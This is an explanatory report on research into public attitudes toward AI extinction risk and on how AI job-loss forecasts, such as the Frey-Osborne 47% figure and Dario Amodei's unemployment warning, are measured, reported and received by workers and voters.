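Before the talk, 93% of the 89 people already agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% did, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. People can agree with such a statement without giving up anything else. In July 2023, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, but probably few of them would have ranked AI above healthcare.

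### How likely extinction must be to come first

Coleman and colleagues had people make that kind of choice, but about extinction from any cause, with AI as one example. They asked 185 Americans and 143 people in China how likely human extinction was, and then how likely it would have to be before preventing it should become "the very highest priority of governments and society in general".

The median American put the chance of extinction at 5% and thought it would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction should be the top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%, and neither difference between the countries was statistically significant. Among Americans, 71% set a threshold higher than their own estimate, as did 64% of Chinese participants. If people apply similar thresholds to AI alone, the typical American would take an expert's estimate of 10% to mean that the danger is real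 but should not be the top priority.

Such high thresholds are hard to defend by counting expected deaths. Suppose a government would give top priority to saving a city of a million people from certain death. With 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 8,000 chance of extinction (0.0125%) has the same expected death toll, so a threshold of 30% is 2,400 times too high by this standard. People may have good reasons to reject the standard, such as doubting that money can reduce the risk by much or feeling a stronger duty to people who are suffering now.

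Many participants, however, contradicted themselves. Of the same 185 Americans, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should already be society's highest priority, but 71.4% set the threshold for making it the highest priority above their own estimate of the risk. At least 34% (62.7 + 71.4 − 100) must therefore have said both that preventing extinction should come first and that extinction wasn't likely enough for that. The median American in this group wanted to spend 11% of the world's income on reducing the risk and thought the world now spends 2%.

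Coleman and colleagues asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. Agreement with a single strong statement is therefore a poor guide to people's priorities.

Coleman and colleagues then tried to change people's priorities in two experiments. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, one group began by saying how likely a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority. The question was meant to make them notice how much worse extinction would be. In the second, with 568 Americans, one group spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Everyone then rated extinction against five current issues, from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly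 favour preventing extinction).

| | First experiment: no city question | First experiment: city question | Second experiment: no training | Second experiment: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median threshold for top priority | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Share with a threshold above their own estimate | 75% | 63% | 61% | 77% |
| Average priority of extinction | 0.54 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

The city question halved the threshold but had no significant effect on priority. The training left the threshold about the same and lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12% to 5%, but people's priorities again stayed the same. This is the best evidence so far that people don't judge how important extinction is by how likely they think it is. It isn't conclusive, because the training also taught people that unlikely disasters can deserve attention, which could have offset the effect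 of the lower estimates.

The control groups in Coleman and colleagues' experiments give some reason to doubt their suggestion that people's priorities may be relatively fixed. People who received neither the city question nor the training averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, although the questions were nearly identical and asked only two months apart. Everyone in the first experiment had just imagined a risk that would kill the whole world's population, which may have raised the priority they gave to extinction by far more than either planned intervention did.

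### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Some critics fear that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

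Participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

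Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses tested. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

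Across all groups, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction warnings add to people's concerns without replacing the existing ones. That is a reasonable conclusion from the ratings, but a person can rate every risk 10 out of 10, while newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time. A study of news coverage or parliamentary debates could show better than a survey whether extinction crowds out other subjects there.

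### Worry and policy in recent polls

In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% of American adults were concerned about human survival, and 38% were very concerned. "Concerned" can describe someone who thinks extinction is likely, someone who thinks it would be terrible, or someone who feels anxious about it.

Rethink Priorities tried to measure anxiety separately in its 2023 survey by asking how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects. It estimated that 72% of US adults worried little or not at all, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Worry was more strongly linked to expecting net harm from AI than to expecting extinction, perhaps because extinction is so abstract. People may well worry more now, after three years of rapid AI progress.

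Extinction also ranks below other dangers when people rate the risks of AI one by one. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026 in which 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction due to the growth of AI. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%).

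Support for regulation is much more common than the belief that extinction is likely. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. About 33% see a high risk of extinction, so if both figures are accurate, at least 53% support such standards without seeing a high risk. About eight in ten told AP-NORC in October that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News, and nearly the same share said this about protecting workers.

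Support falls when the policy is stricter. When Quinnipiac offered four options on the pace of AI development, 47% of people chose slowing down, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

A ban on advanced AI can look popular or unpopular depending on the alternative offered, so its advocates and opponents can both quote accurate figures. For its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between pairs of approaches to the most advanced AI. An outright ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but a ban on more powerful AI lost to mandatory standards by 21% to 66%. At least 42% of the voters (63 − 21) therefore chose a ban over no regulation but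 did not choose one over standards.

A poll published by the Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, suggests that extinction carries little special weight even as an argument against building superhuman AI. For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm Bryson Gillette gave 2,000 Americans a description of such AI and a list of possible risks. The potential extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it according to 66%, while 65% said the same about AI replacing human decision-making and about power becoming concentrated in whoever creates the technology. Extinction should have been well ahead if people weighed these risks by how bad they would be.

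The description may have affected the answers. People read that superhuman AI might arrive within months or even weeks of AI that matches human experts, and that critics warn of "extreme risks". They also read about enormous benefits. People who knew more about what AI can already do were more likely to call extinction a good reason to stop (79%, against 48% of those who knew least).

None of these polls shows that a belief about extinction causes someone to support a policy. Rethink Priorities found that people who thought extinction within 50 years more likely also tended to support a pause in AI development. The link with support for a federal regulator was weaker and not robust. Distrust of technology companies, for example, might lead people both to give high estimates and to want strict rules.

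### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied an expert's percentage to measure its effect on the public. Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of the headlines but not the size of the risk. Coleman and colleagues changed people's own estimates by teaching them a method of reasoning.

One of the ten arguments about risk in the AI Impacts survey told people that experts put substantial credence on human extinction, "e.g. 5%". Of all eleven arguments, including one about music, it was the least successful at raising estimates. A reader commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* offered a likely reason. Most people who typed a number or used a slider had started above 5%, so the experts' figure gave them a reason to lower their estimates. Someone who began at the median of 11% and moved halfway towards the experts would end at 8%.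 An estimate that its author considers alarming can therefore reassure people whose own estimates were higher.

The same reader suggested repeating the test with named people whose estimates are further apart, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. That would be more realistic, but it would mix the effect of the number with that of the person's reputation. To separate them, researchers would have to attribute different figures to the same unnamed expert, and give another group the same warning without a figure.

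In *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds of a game with a 2.5%, 5% or 10% chance of "extinction", which wiped out their accumulated bonus. Players could take those chances as given, but someone who hears an expert put the chance of real extinction at 10% must also decide whether to believe it, and can't learn from playing another round.

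An experiment on how people respond to experts' percentages would need a large but feasible sample. If a higher figure raised support for a policy from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need about 2,500 per group to detect a rise from 6% to 8% in the share who put AI among their top two issues. Four groups of that size would total 10,000 people, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

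## What job-loss forecasts measure

The most famous job-loss figure, 47% of US jobs, was not a forecast of how many jobs would disappear. Job forecasts still seem easier to understand than estimates of extinction, because statisticians count jobs every month.

### The 47% figure

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne published the figure in a 2013 Oxford working paper, *The Future of Employment*. They first held a workshop with machine learning researchers, where they labelled only the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. They marked an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks and 0 if it couldn't.

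Frey and Osborne then used a statistical model to extend these labels to 702 occupations, using nine ratings from a US government database of what each occupation demands, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. Based on which ratings went with a label of 1, the model calculated the probability that each occupation was automatable, such as 98% for bookkeeping clerks. Frey and Osborne counted every occupation above 70% as high risk. These employed 47% of US workers, or about 65 million people.

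The 98% is roughly the model's confidence that the experts would have given bookkeeping clerks a 1. It isn't the chance that a particular clerk will lose their job, or the share of clerks who will. Frey and Osborne wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, since that also depends on wages, regulation and public resistance. They said only that the work was potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two".

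Many people heard that 47% of jobs would disappear. Frey complained to *The Economist* in 2019 that people thought he expected half of all jobs to be automated within a decade or two. People who misread the estimate this way take "potentially automatable" to mean "automated", assume that automating an occupation eliminates its jobs, and treat a loose remark about timing as a deadline. US payrolls grew from about 136 million in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. That counts against the popular version of the claim, but not against the original, which was not a prediction about total employment.

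In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn recalculated the figure for the OECD and got 9%, for the United States and on average across 21 countries. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities but matched them to a survey that asked individual workers what they do on the job. People with the same job title often do different tasks. Only 24% of bookkeeping clerks, for example, could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Arntz and her colleagues gave each worker a separate probability, and the 9% is the share of workers above 70%.

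The cutoff makes the gap look larger than the disagreement behind it. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers with an average automation probability of 77%. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as high risk. If 40 of them have a 95% probability and the other 60 have 65%, the average is the same, but the task-based method counts only the 40. In a 2017 follow-up, Arntz and her colleagues got 38% from their US data when they treated everyone in an occupation alike, and 9% when they allowed for differences between workers. Those differences therefore explain most of the gap, and the remaining 9 points come from using different data.

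The 9% estimate isn't clearly better, because the model behind it also used workers' education and income, which have little bearing on whether a machine can do their bookkeeping. Both figures also depend on what experts thought in 2013, when originality and persuasion seemed to protect a job from automation. Language models have since become good at tasks that require these skills, so neither figure is a sound guide to what AI can do now.

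### Exposure and displacement

More recent studies usually measure exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used version in which a task counts as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes. A task counts half if the model would need extra software to achieve this.

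Displacement is the loss of jobs to machines, and it can't be predicted from exposure alone. Suppose a bookkeeper works 40 hours a week, and AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up 20 of them. Her exposure is 50%, and she can now finish in 30 hours. A firm with four such bookkeepers could dismiss one, take on a third more clients or shorten everyone's hours, and exposure would be the same in each case.

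Economists don't seem to treat exposure as a forecast. When Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030, the answers were unrelated to the occupations' exposure scores.

News reports often put estimates of what AI could do beside counts of layoffs that employers attribute to it. The Miami Herald reported a Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that AI can already perform the work of 11.7% of the US labour market, and that employers cited AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 US layoffs in 2025, about 0.03% of jobs. These figures don't conflict, because they measure different things. The layoff count is also weak evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced, since a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, and the count excludes jobs left unfilled because of AI.

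### What Amodei said

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) first published Dario Amodei's job forecast on 28 May. It paraphrased him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years. The nearest figure in Amodei's own words was "20% of people don't have jobs", from a scenario in which cancer is cured and the economy grows by 10% a year.

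Taken literally, Amodei's figure of 20% of people without jobs would be lower than the current share. About 62% of American adults are working or looking for work, and unemployment is 4.2%, so around 41% of adults have no job (1 − 0.62 × 0.958). Most of them are retired, studying or caring for someone. Amodei presumably meant 20% of people who want to work, but the slip shows how easily people can confuse one job statistic with another.

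Tech.co's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out White-Collar Jobs* dropped "entry-level" from Amodei's forecast, which made it several times as large. When Amodei repeated his warning in September 2025, Axios' *Jobs crisis in plain sight* (2025) replaced his figure of 10 to 20% unemployment with the word "soaring". It added that Ford's chief executive had said almost the same thing, although he had spoken of half of all white-collar workers, not just entry-level ones.

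Amodei returned to the subject in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Fortune wrote that he predicted half of entry-level white-collar jobs "will be eliminated" within one to five years, where Axios had originally written "could". The deadline also became less clear, because five years ends in May 2030 if counted from the first interview and in January 2031 if counted from the Davos speech.

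In May 2026 Amodei offered a more hopeful argument, which Lichtenberg reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (2026). Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time, making them about ten times as productive. He was drawing on the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who noticed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient.

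Whether jobs survive this depends on demand. If each lawyer can do ten times as much work, clients must want ten times as much legal work to keep the same number of lawyers employed. If demand rises only fourfold, 40% of the lawyers can do all the work. Amodei added that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". Clients may well take years to find uses for the extra cheap legal advice.

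Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind or found the earlier message too damaging to Anthropic. The second explanation became less convincing in June, when Amodei again warned of lasting job loss and called for measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income. According to Fortune, he said he wanted governments and companies to have time to adapt and wasn't trying to be a "prophet of doom".

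The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside his June essay is more cautious than his original forecast. In it, the company expects some displacement, "though we cannot say how much", and plans for several levels of disruption, including unemployment of about 5% and about 10%. It presents these as scenarios for policymakers to prepare for and attaches no probabilities to them. Neither the hopeful argument in May nor the June framework explicitly withdrew the 2025 figures.

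### From entry-level jobs to an unemployment rate

The second half of Amodei's forecast doesn't follow from the first without several more numbers, which Axios didn't report. Of every 100 people in the US labour force, 4.2 are unemployed. Karger and colleagues put white-collar jobs, defined narrowly as business and analytical roles, at 20.4% of the labour force. If a quarter of those are entry-level, they make up 5.1 jobs per 100 people, and losing half would remove 2.55, or about 4 million jobs nationwide.

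The effect on unemployment then depends on what happens to the people who held those jobs. The table compares three sets of assumptions.

| | Narrow definition, nobody finds work | Narrow definition, most move on | Broad definition, nobody finds work |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-collar jobs per 100 people in the labour force | 20.4 | 20.4 | 45 (assumed) |
| Entry-level share of those jobs | One-quarter (assumed) | One-quarter (assumed) | One-third (assumed) |
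| Jobs lost if half disappear | 2.55 | 2.55 | 7.5 |
| Displaced workers who find other jobs | None (assumed) | Half (assumed) | None (assumed) |
| Displaced workers who stop looking | None (assumed) | One-quarter (assumed) | None (assumed) |
| Resulting unemployment rate | 6.8% | 4.9% | 11.7% |

People who stop looking for work leave the labour force and no longer count as unemployed. In the second case, the unemployment rate would therefore rise to (4.2 + 0.64) ÷ (100 − 0.64), or 4.9%. Few people would notice the rise, even though half of all entry-level white-collar jobs had disappeared.

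Only the third case reaches Amodei's range, and it barely does. Unemployment of 20% would require the loss of 15.8 jobs per 100, or about 26 million jobs, which fits Axios' remark that AI could wipe out tens of millions of jobs. That is more than twice the loss in the third case. Many of the lost jobs would have to be senior jobs or jobs outside offices. Jobs in shops and restaurants, for example, might disappear because people who had lost their salaries were spending less there.

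The example also shows how much Tech.co's omission matters. Even on the narrow definition, half of all white-collar jobs is 10.2 per 100, and losing them would raise unemployment to 14.4% if nobody found other work.

These calculations leave out any new jobs that AI creates and the pace of the losses. Spread evenly over five years, a loss of 2.55 jobs per 100 is about half a job per 100 each year. Employers could cut that many without dismissing anyone, by not replacing junior staff who leave or are promoted, and the people affected would then be graduates who never get a first job.

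### What economists expect

Karger and colleagues collected much more carefully defined forecasts between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Participants received historical data and spent eight hours on the survey on average. They gave unconditional forecasts, which reflect everything they expect to happen. They also gave conditional forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, much like those of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

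The survey asked about unemployment and about labour force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Median forecast for the United States | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment in 2030, unconditional | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| Unemployment in 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 6.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
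| Participation in 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 59.7% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 58.0% |

None of the four groups forecast unemployment close to Amodei's range for 2030, even assuming rapid progress. Participants also gave a rate that they thought unemployment had only a 10% chance of exceeding. For 2030, the median economist's answer was 7.8% with no assumption about AI progress and 9.9% assuming rapid progress. So a typical economist thinks unemployment is unlikely to reach 10% by 2030, even if AI can do most things better than people can.

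Labour force participation may capture the effects of AI better than unemployment does, because it falls when discouraged workers stop looking for jobs. It also falls when people retire, and the population is ageing. To separate the two causes, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' participation forecasts for 2050 under rapid AI progress (55.0%) and slow progress (59.2%). The difference of 4.2 percentage points equals about 11 million of the 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, which they rounded down to 10 million and described as "lost jobs".

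That phrase is a little too strong, since some of those people might have stopped working because AI had made them rich. Karger and colleagues also caution that worlds with fast and slow AI progress may differ in ways other than AI. The 10 million figure applies only if progress is rapid, and economists gave that an average probability of 14%. Participants in this survey, as in the earlier panel's, were estimating how a panel of experts would classify progress. The unconditional forecast for 2050 is only 0.9 percentage points below the slow-progress forecast, or about 2.4 million people by the same method.

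Two trade publications ran contrasting headlines about the study. HCAMag, which is written for human resources managers, chose *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*. InvestmentNews emphasised the more modest expectations with *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it*. Both headlines are defensible, but someone who saw only the first would be unlikely to guess that the 10 million figure was a forecast for 2050 or that it depended on a scenario economists thought improbable.

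Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive. Many expected businesses to take years to adopt it, as they did with electricity and personal computers, so faster AI progress than the economists expected wouldn't by itself show that they were wrong about jobs. Under rapid progress, the AI specialists' median forecast for unemployment in 2050 was 8%, compared with the economists' 6%.

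The economists may not be typical of their profession. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI specialists, and only 147 (3%) finished the survey. They weighted the economists' answers to correct for differences in experience and region, but those who took part may still differ in opinion from those who declined.

### The evidence so far

The first year of Amodei's window has passed without a visible rise in overall unemployment. In *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, Lichtenberg (2026) reported an analysis by Peter McCrory, the head of economics at Amodei's company. Unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026 and had not risen faster among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people automate with Anthropic's model Claude. McCrory also found no occupation in which Claude handles every task, which was the standard that Frey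 and Osborne's experts had applied. He doesn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher by July 2027, a forecast that people can check well before Amodei's deadline.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, using job advertisements and a large government household survey. They compared occupations with different levels of exposure before and after generative AI spread, and found no statistically significant change in vacancies or layoffs, although workers feared far more displacement. The estimates were precise enough to rule out losses close to the scale of the public warnings. But this method detects only differences between occupations, so it would miss a drop in hiring if AI made employers equally reluctant to hire in exposed and unexposed occupations.

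The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. McCrory found that hiring had slowed for them in roles highly exposed to AI. A 2025 study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which Karger and colleagues review, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no stronger at firms that had adopted generative AI, which is a good reason to doubt that AI caused the decline, at least in Denmark.

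In September 2025, 20 chief executives told Axios privately that they were scaling back their hiring plans because of AI. Low unemployment could hide such a change, since a graduate who takes a restaurant job still counts as employed. But executives' plans are weaker evidence than their actions, and Hartley and colleagues found no significant fall in vacancies in occupations exposed to AI.

A 2026 study by Davis, which Karger and colleagues also review, found that employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, although wages there had not fallen. The timing makes the cause uncertain. ChatGPT had only just appeared and could do little office work unaided. Companies had also hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, and interest rates were rising sharply. AI may have deepened or prolonged a slowdown that began for other reasons.

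By the end of 2030, anyone will be able to check whether the white-collar share of the labour force has risen from 20.4% to 21%, as the economists expected, and whether unemployment has reached Amodei's range. His prediction about entry-level white-collar jobs will be harder to check because there is no official count of them. He also said only what AI "could" do and gave no probability, so an unemployment rate of 4% wouldn't strictly contradict him. A rate of 10% wouldn't prove that AI was the cause, since US unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 after a financial crisis in which AI played no part. To attribute a future rise to AI, researchers would need evidence such as larger job losses at firms that had adopted it, which the Danish study looked for and didn't find.

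## How workers and voters respond to job-loss forecasts

Forecasts of job loss usually include a timeframe, such as Dario Amodei's one to five years. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a shorter timeframe makes people more worried or more willing to support government help for workers.

### Three dates for losing a job

Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to threaten jobs by 2026, 2030 or 2060, replacing workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The control group got no date. All participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, rated how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income (a regular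 payment to everyone).

UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that shorter timelines generally raised neither worry nor support for any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, people who had read a forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but no more supportive of the policies. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) calls the rise in concern modest and adds that only the 2060 forecast, of the three, significantly raised worry about job loss. That article's headline goes too far, because the experiment measured how much a forecast changed people's worry, and many may have been worried already.

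The experiment could also have missed small effects. If each group had about 610 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support for a policy from 50% to 58%, but would usually have missed a rise to 53%.

Only the most distant date, 2060, raised worry significantly, which seems odd. The university's article suggests that people found 2060 more believable than 2026. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible the forecasts seemed, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In a Swedish survey, *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), many respondents thought human-level AI was more than 20 years away, and they would probably dismiss a forecast for 2026. But Americans in an earlier pilot study, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, gave median probabilities of 44% that such AI would exist by 2027 and 62% by 2037, so they would hardly have found 2030 absurd.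 In Menon and Zhang's experiment, people who read about rapid progress also predicted automation somewhat sooner, so they didn't ignore the near dates completely.

Chance is at least as good an explanation as disbelief in near dates. Suppose the 2060 forecast raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast raised it by 0.09. With 610 people per group, the standard error of each effect would be about 0.06, so only the 2060 effect would be statistically significant. But the gap between the two effects would be 0.04, far too small to show that the 2060 forecast worried people more. To test believability directly, researchers could randomly pair each date with a strong or weak justification. If people dismiss near dates as implausible, a strong justification should increase worry most for the 2026 forecast.

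### A number for one's own occupation

In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) gave workers a percentage forecast for their own occupation. They surveyed 4,284 Americans aged 24 to 54 who were working or looking for work in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released. They asked each person how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, within ten years because of automation, robots and AI. The average answer was 35%, though 18% of respondents saw no risk at all and 3% were certain they would be replaced.

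About half of the workers then saw a figure for their occupation and how it compared with their own answer, in red if the figure was higher and in green if it was lower. The figure was the average answer that people in similar jobs had given in a 2020 survey, not a measured risk. Golin and Rauh told some workers that the figure came from a study by expert economists at the University of Oxford, and others that it was the opinion of people like them. Both descriptions were partly true, because economists at Oxford had analysed the survey.

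The table shows what happened when the figure was at least 50 percentage points higher than the worker's own estimate.

| Outcome | Effect of seeing a much higher figure |
|---|---|
| Preferred average income tax rate | 4 percentage points higher |
| Preferred universal basic income | Roughly doubled |
| Intention to join or stay in a union | 9.3 percentage points higher |
| Share who see inequality as a problem | 10 percentage points higher |
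| Intention to retrain | No clear change |
| Intention to switch occupation | No clear change |

These effects apply to an unusual minority of workers. A worker could get news that bad only if the figure for their occupation was 50% or more, well above workers' average estimate of 35%. Across all workers, a figure 100 points above a person's own estimate raised their preferred income tax rate by 1.9 percentage points. A more ordinary gap of 20 points would therefore raise it by about 0.4 points.

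Workers who saw a figure lower than their own estimate did not want less redistribution. Those who saw a figure at least 50 points lower did become less supportive of government spending on retraining and income support for the poor. Telling workers that the figure came from experts made no clear difference. The effect on preferences for redistribution was larger when the figure came from "people like you" than when it came from experts, but that difference could easily be chance.

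Golin and Rauh combined intentions to retrain, switch occupation and join a union into one score. Before anyone saw a figure, workers who were certain of losing their jobs scored 0.87 standard deviations higher than otherwise similar workers who saw no risk. Surprisingly, showing people a higher risk left the score unchanged. People who already want to leave an occupation may be more pessimistic about its future, which would produce the correlation even if fear led no one to retrain. A percentage also doesn't tell workers which new skill would be safer, while joining a union or supporting higher benefits doesn't require knowing that.

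German workers responded differently when Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, told a random group of them how far machines could automate their occupation. The information made them more concerned about their professional future and more willing to take further training, by about five percentage points in the most automatable occupations. They may have responded differently because they had underestimated the risk on average, so the information was mostly bad news, whereas about 45% of workers in the American experiment learned that the risk was lower than they had thought. The German workers also learned what machines could do, which may be more useful for choosing a training course than a colleague's guess about layoffs.

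### Whether the warning has to be personal

Personal relevance could explain why Golin and Rauh's experiment changed people's views on policy and Menon and Zhang's did not. In a 2022 experiment by Ladreit, which Golin and Rauh describe, information about automation across the whole economy changed people's expectations for the economy, but not their views of their own occupation or of public policy.

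The two American results may not conflict, because the experiments differed in other ways too. Menon and Zhang varied when people would lose their jobs, while Golin and Rauh varied how likely they were to lose them. The effects that Golin and Rauh found for ordinary surprises were also so small that an experiment the size of Menon and Zhang's would probably have missed them.

General warnings can also change opinions about policy. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI from an invented politician. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised that share by 6.7 percentage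 points. The balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

None of the statements mentioned the reader's own occupation, so a warning doesn't have to mention voters' own jobs to affect what they want. However, each statement also included policies to match its outlook. The pessimistic politician, for example, promised to protect workers from automation and AI, and readers may have responded to that promise as much as to the prediction of job losses.

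An average effect near zero can also result from large changes in opposite directions. If half of Menon and Zhang's participants had become 5 points more supportive of retraining and the other half 5 points less, the average would have stayed the same. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Americans and Germans scientific information about the likely effects of automation on the labour market. The information reduced their concerns, but its effect on the policies they wanted depended on their prior beliefs, and some groups' preferences moved in opposite directions.

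*The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* found, in a sample of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, that people who see AI as a threat to workers and consumers tend to prefer policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. Someone could therefore become much more worried about AI without becoming more supportive of retraining.

Two newer studies give people information about their own jobs. *AI Survey France* (Aghion et al., 2026), an experiment registered in April, shows a random group of French respondents an infographic on how far AI could automate, improve or simplify the work in their occupation. The outcomes include trust, well-being and policy preferences. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, on the programme of an April 2026 conference, tests what happens when people learn that they have misjudged the automation risk of their own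 job. Neither the registration nor the conference listing gives results. The cleanest test of personal relevance would show everyone the same percentage, but tell half that it applied to their own occupation and half that it applied to the whole workforce.

People who say they want action often do very little. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a Change.org petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% signed when they got the link. The other experiments measured only what people said they wanted or intended, so any effects on behaviour could be much smaller than the effects they found.

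### What American workers expect

People also form their own estimates. Hartley and colleagues asked US workers for the probability that they would lose their job to generative AI in the next two years. The average answer was 20%. It was 25% among workers who used AI at work and 18% among those who did not.

Few workers hold the average view. Among those who did not use AI at work, the mean estimate of the chance of job loss was 18%, but the median was under 5% because 53% gave an answer below that. The other 47% must have averaged at least 33% to produce that mean. Some of them may have written 50% because they had no idea, as people often do in surveys about other risks. The typical non-user sees far less risk than the one-in-five chance that a headline could accurately attribute to the average worker.

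Hartley and colleagues compare the 20% with workers' perceived risk of losing a job for any reason, which a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey measured at 13% over the following year. The 20% covers two years, over which a 13% annual risk comes to 24% (1 − 0.87²). If workers still expected the same total risk, AI would account for most of it. That seems implausible because employers had attributed only a small share of layoffs to AI, but the figures come from different surveys and years.

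Workers may also give too little weight to the time period they are asked about. At a constant yearly risk, a 20% chance over two years would become 67% over ten years (1 − 0.8⁵). Workers surveyed by Golin and Rauh in 2022 gave an average of only 35% for ten years, even though the question also covered robots and other automation. Fear has probably grown since ChatGPT appeared, which could explain part of the gap. But if people give much the same answer for two years as for ten, that would help explain why the dates in Menon and Zhang's study made so little difference.

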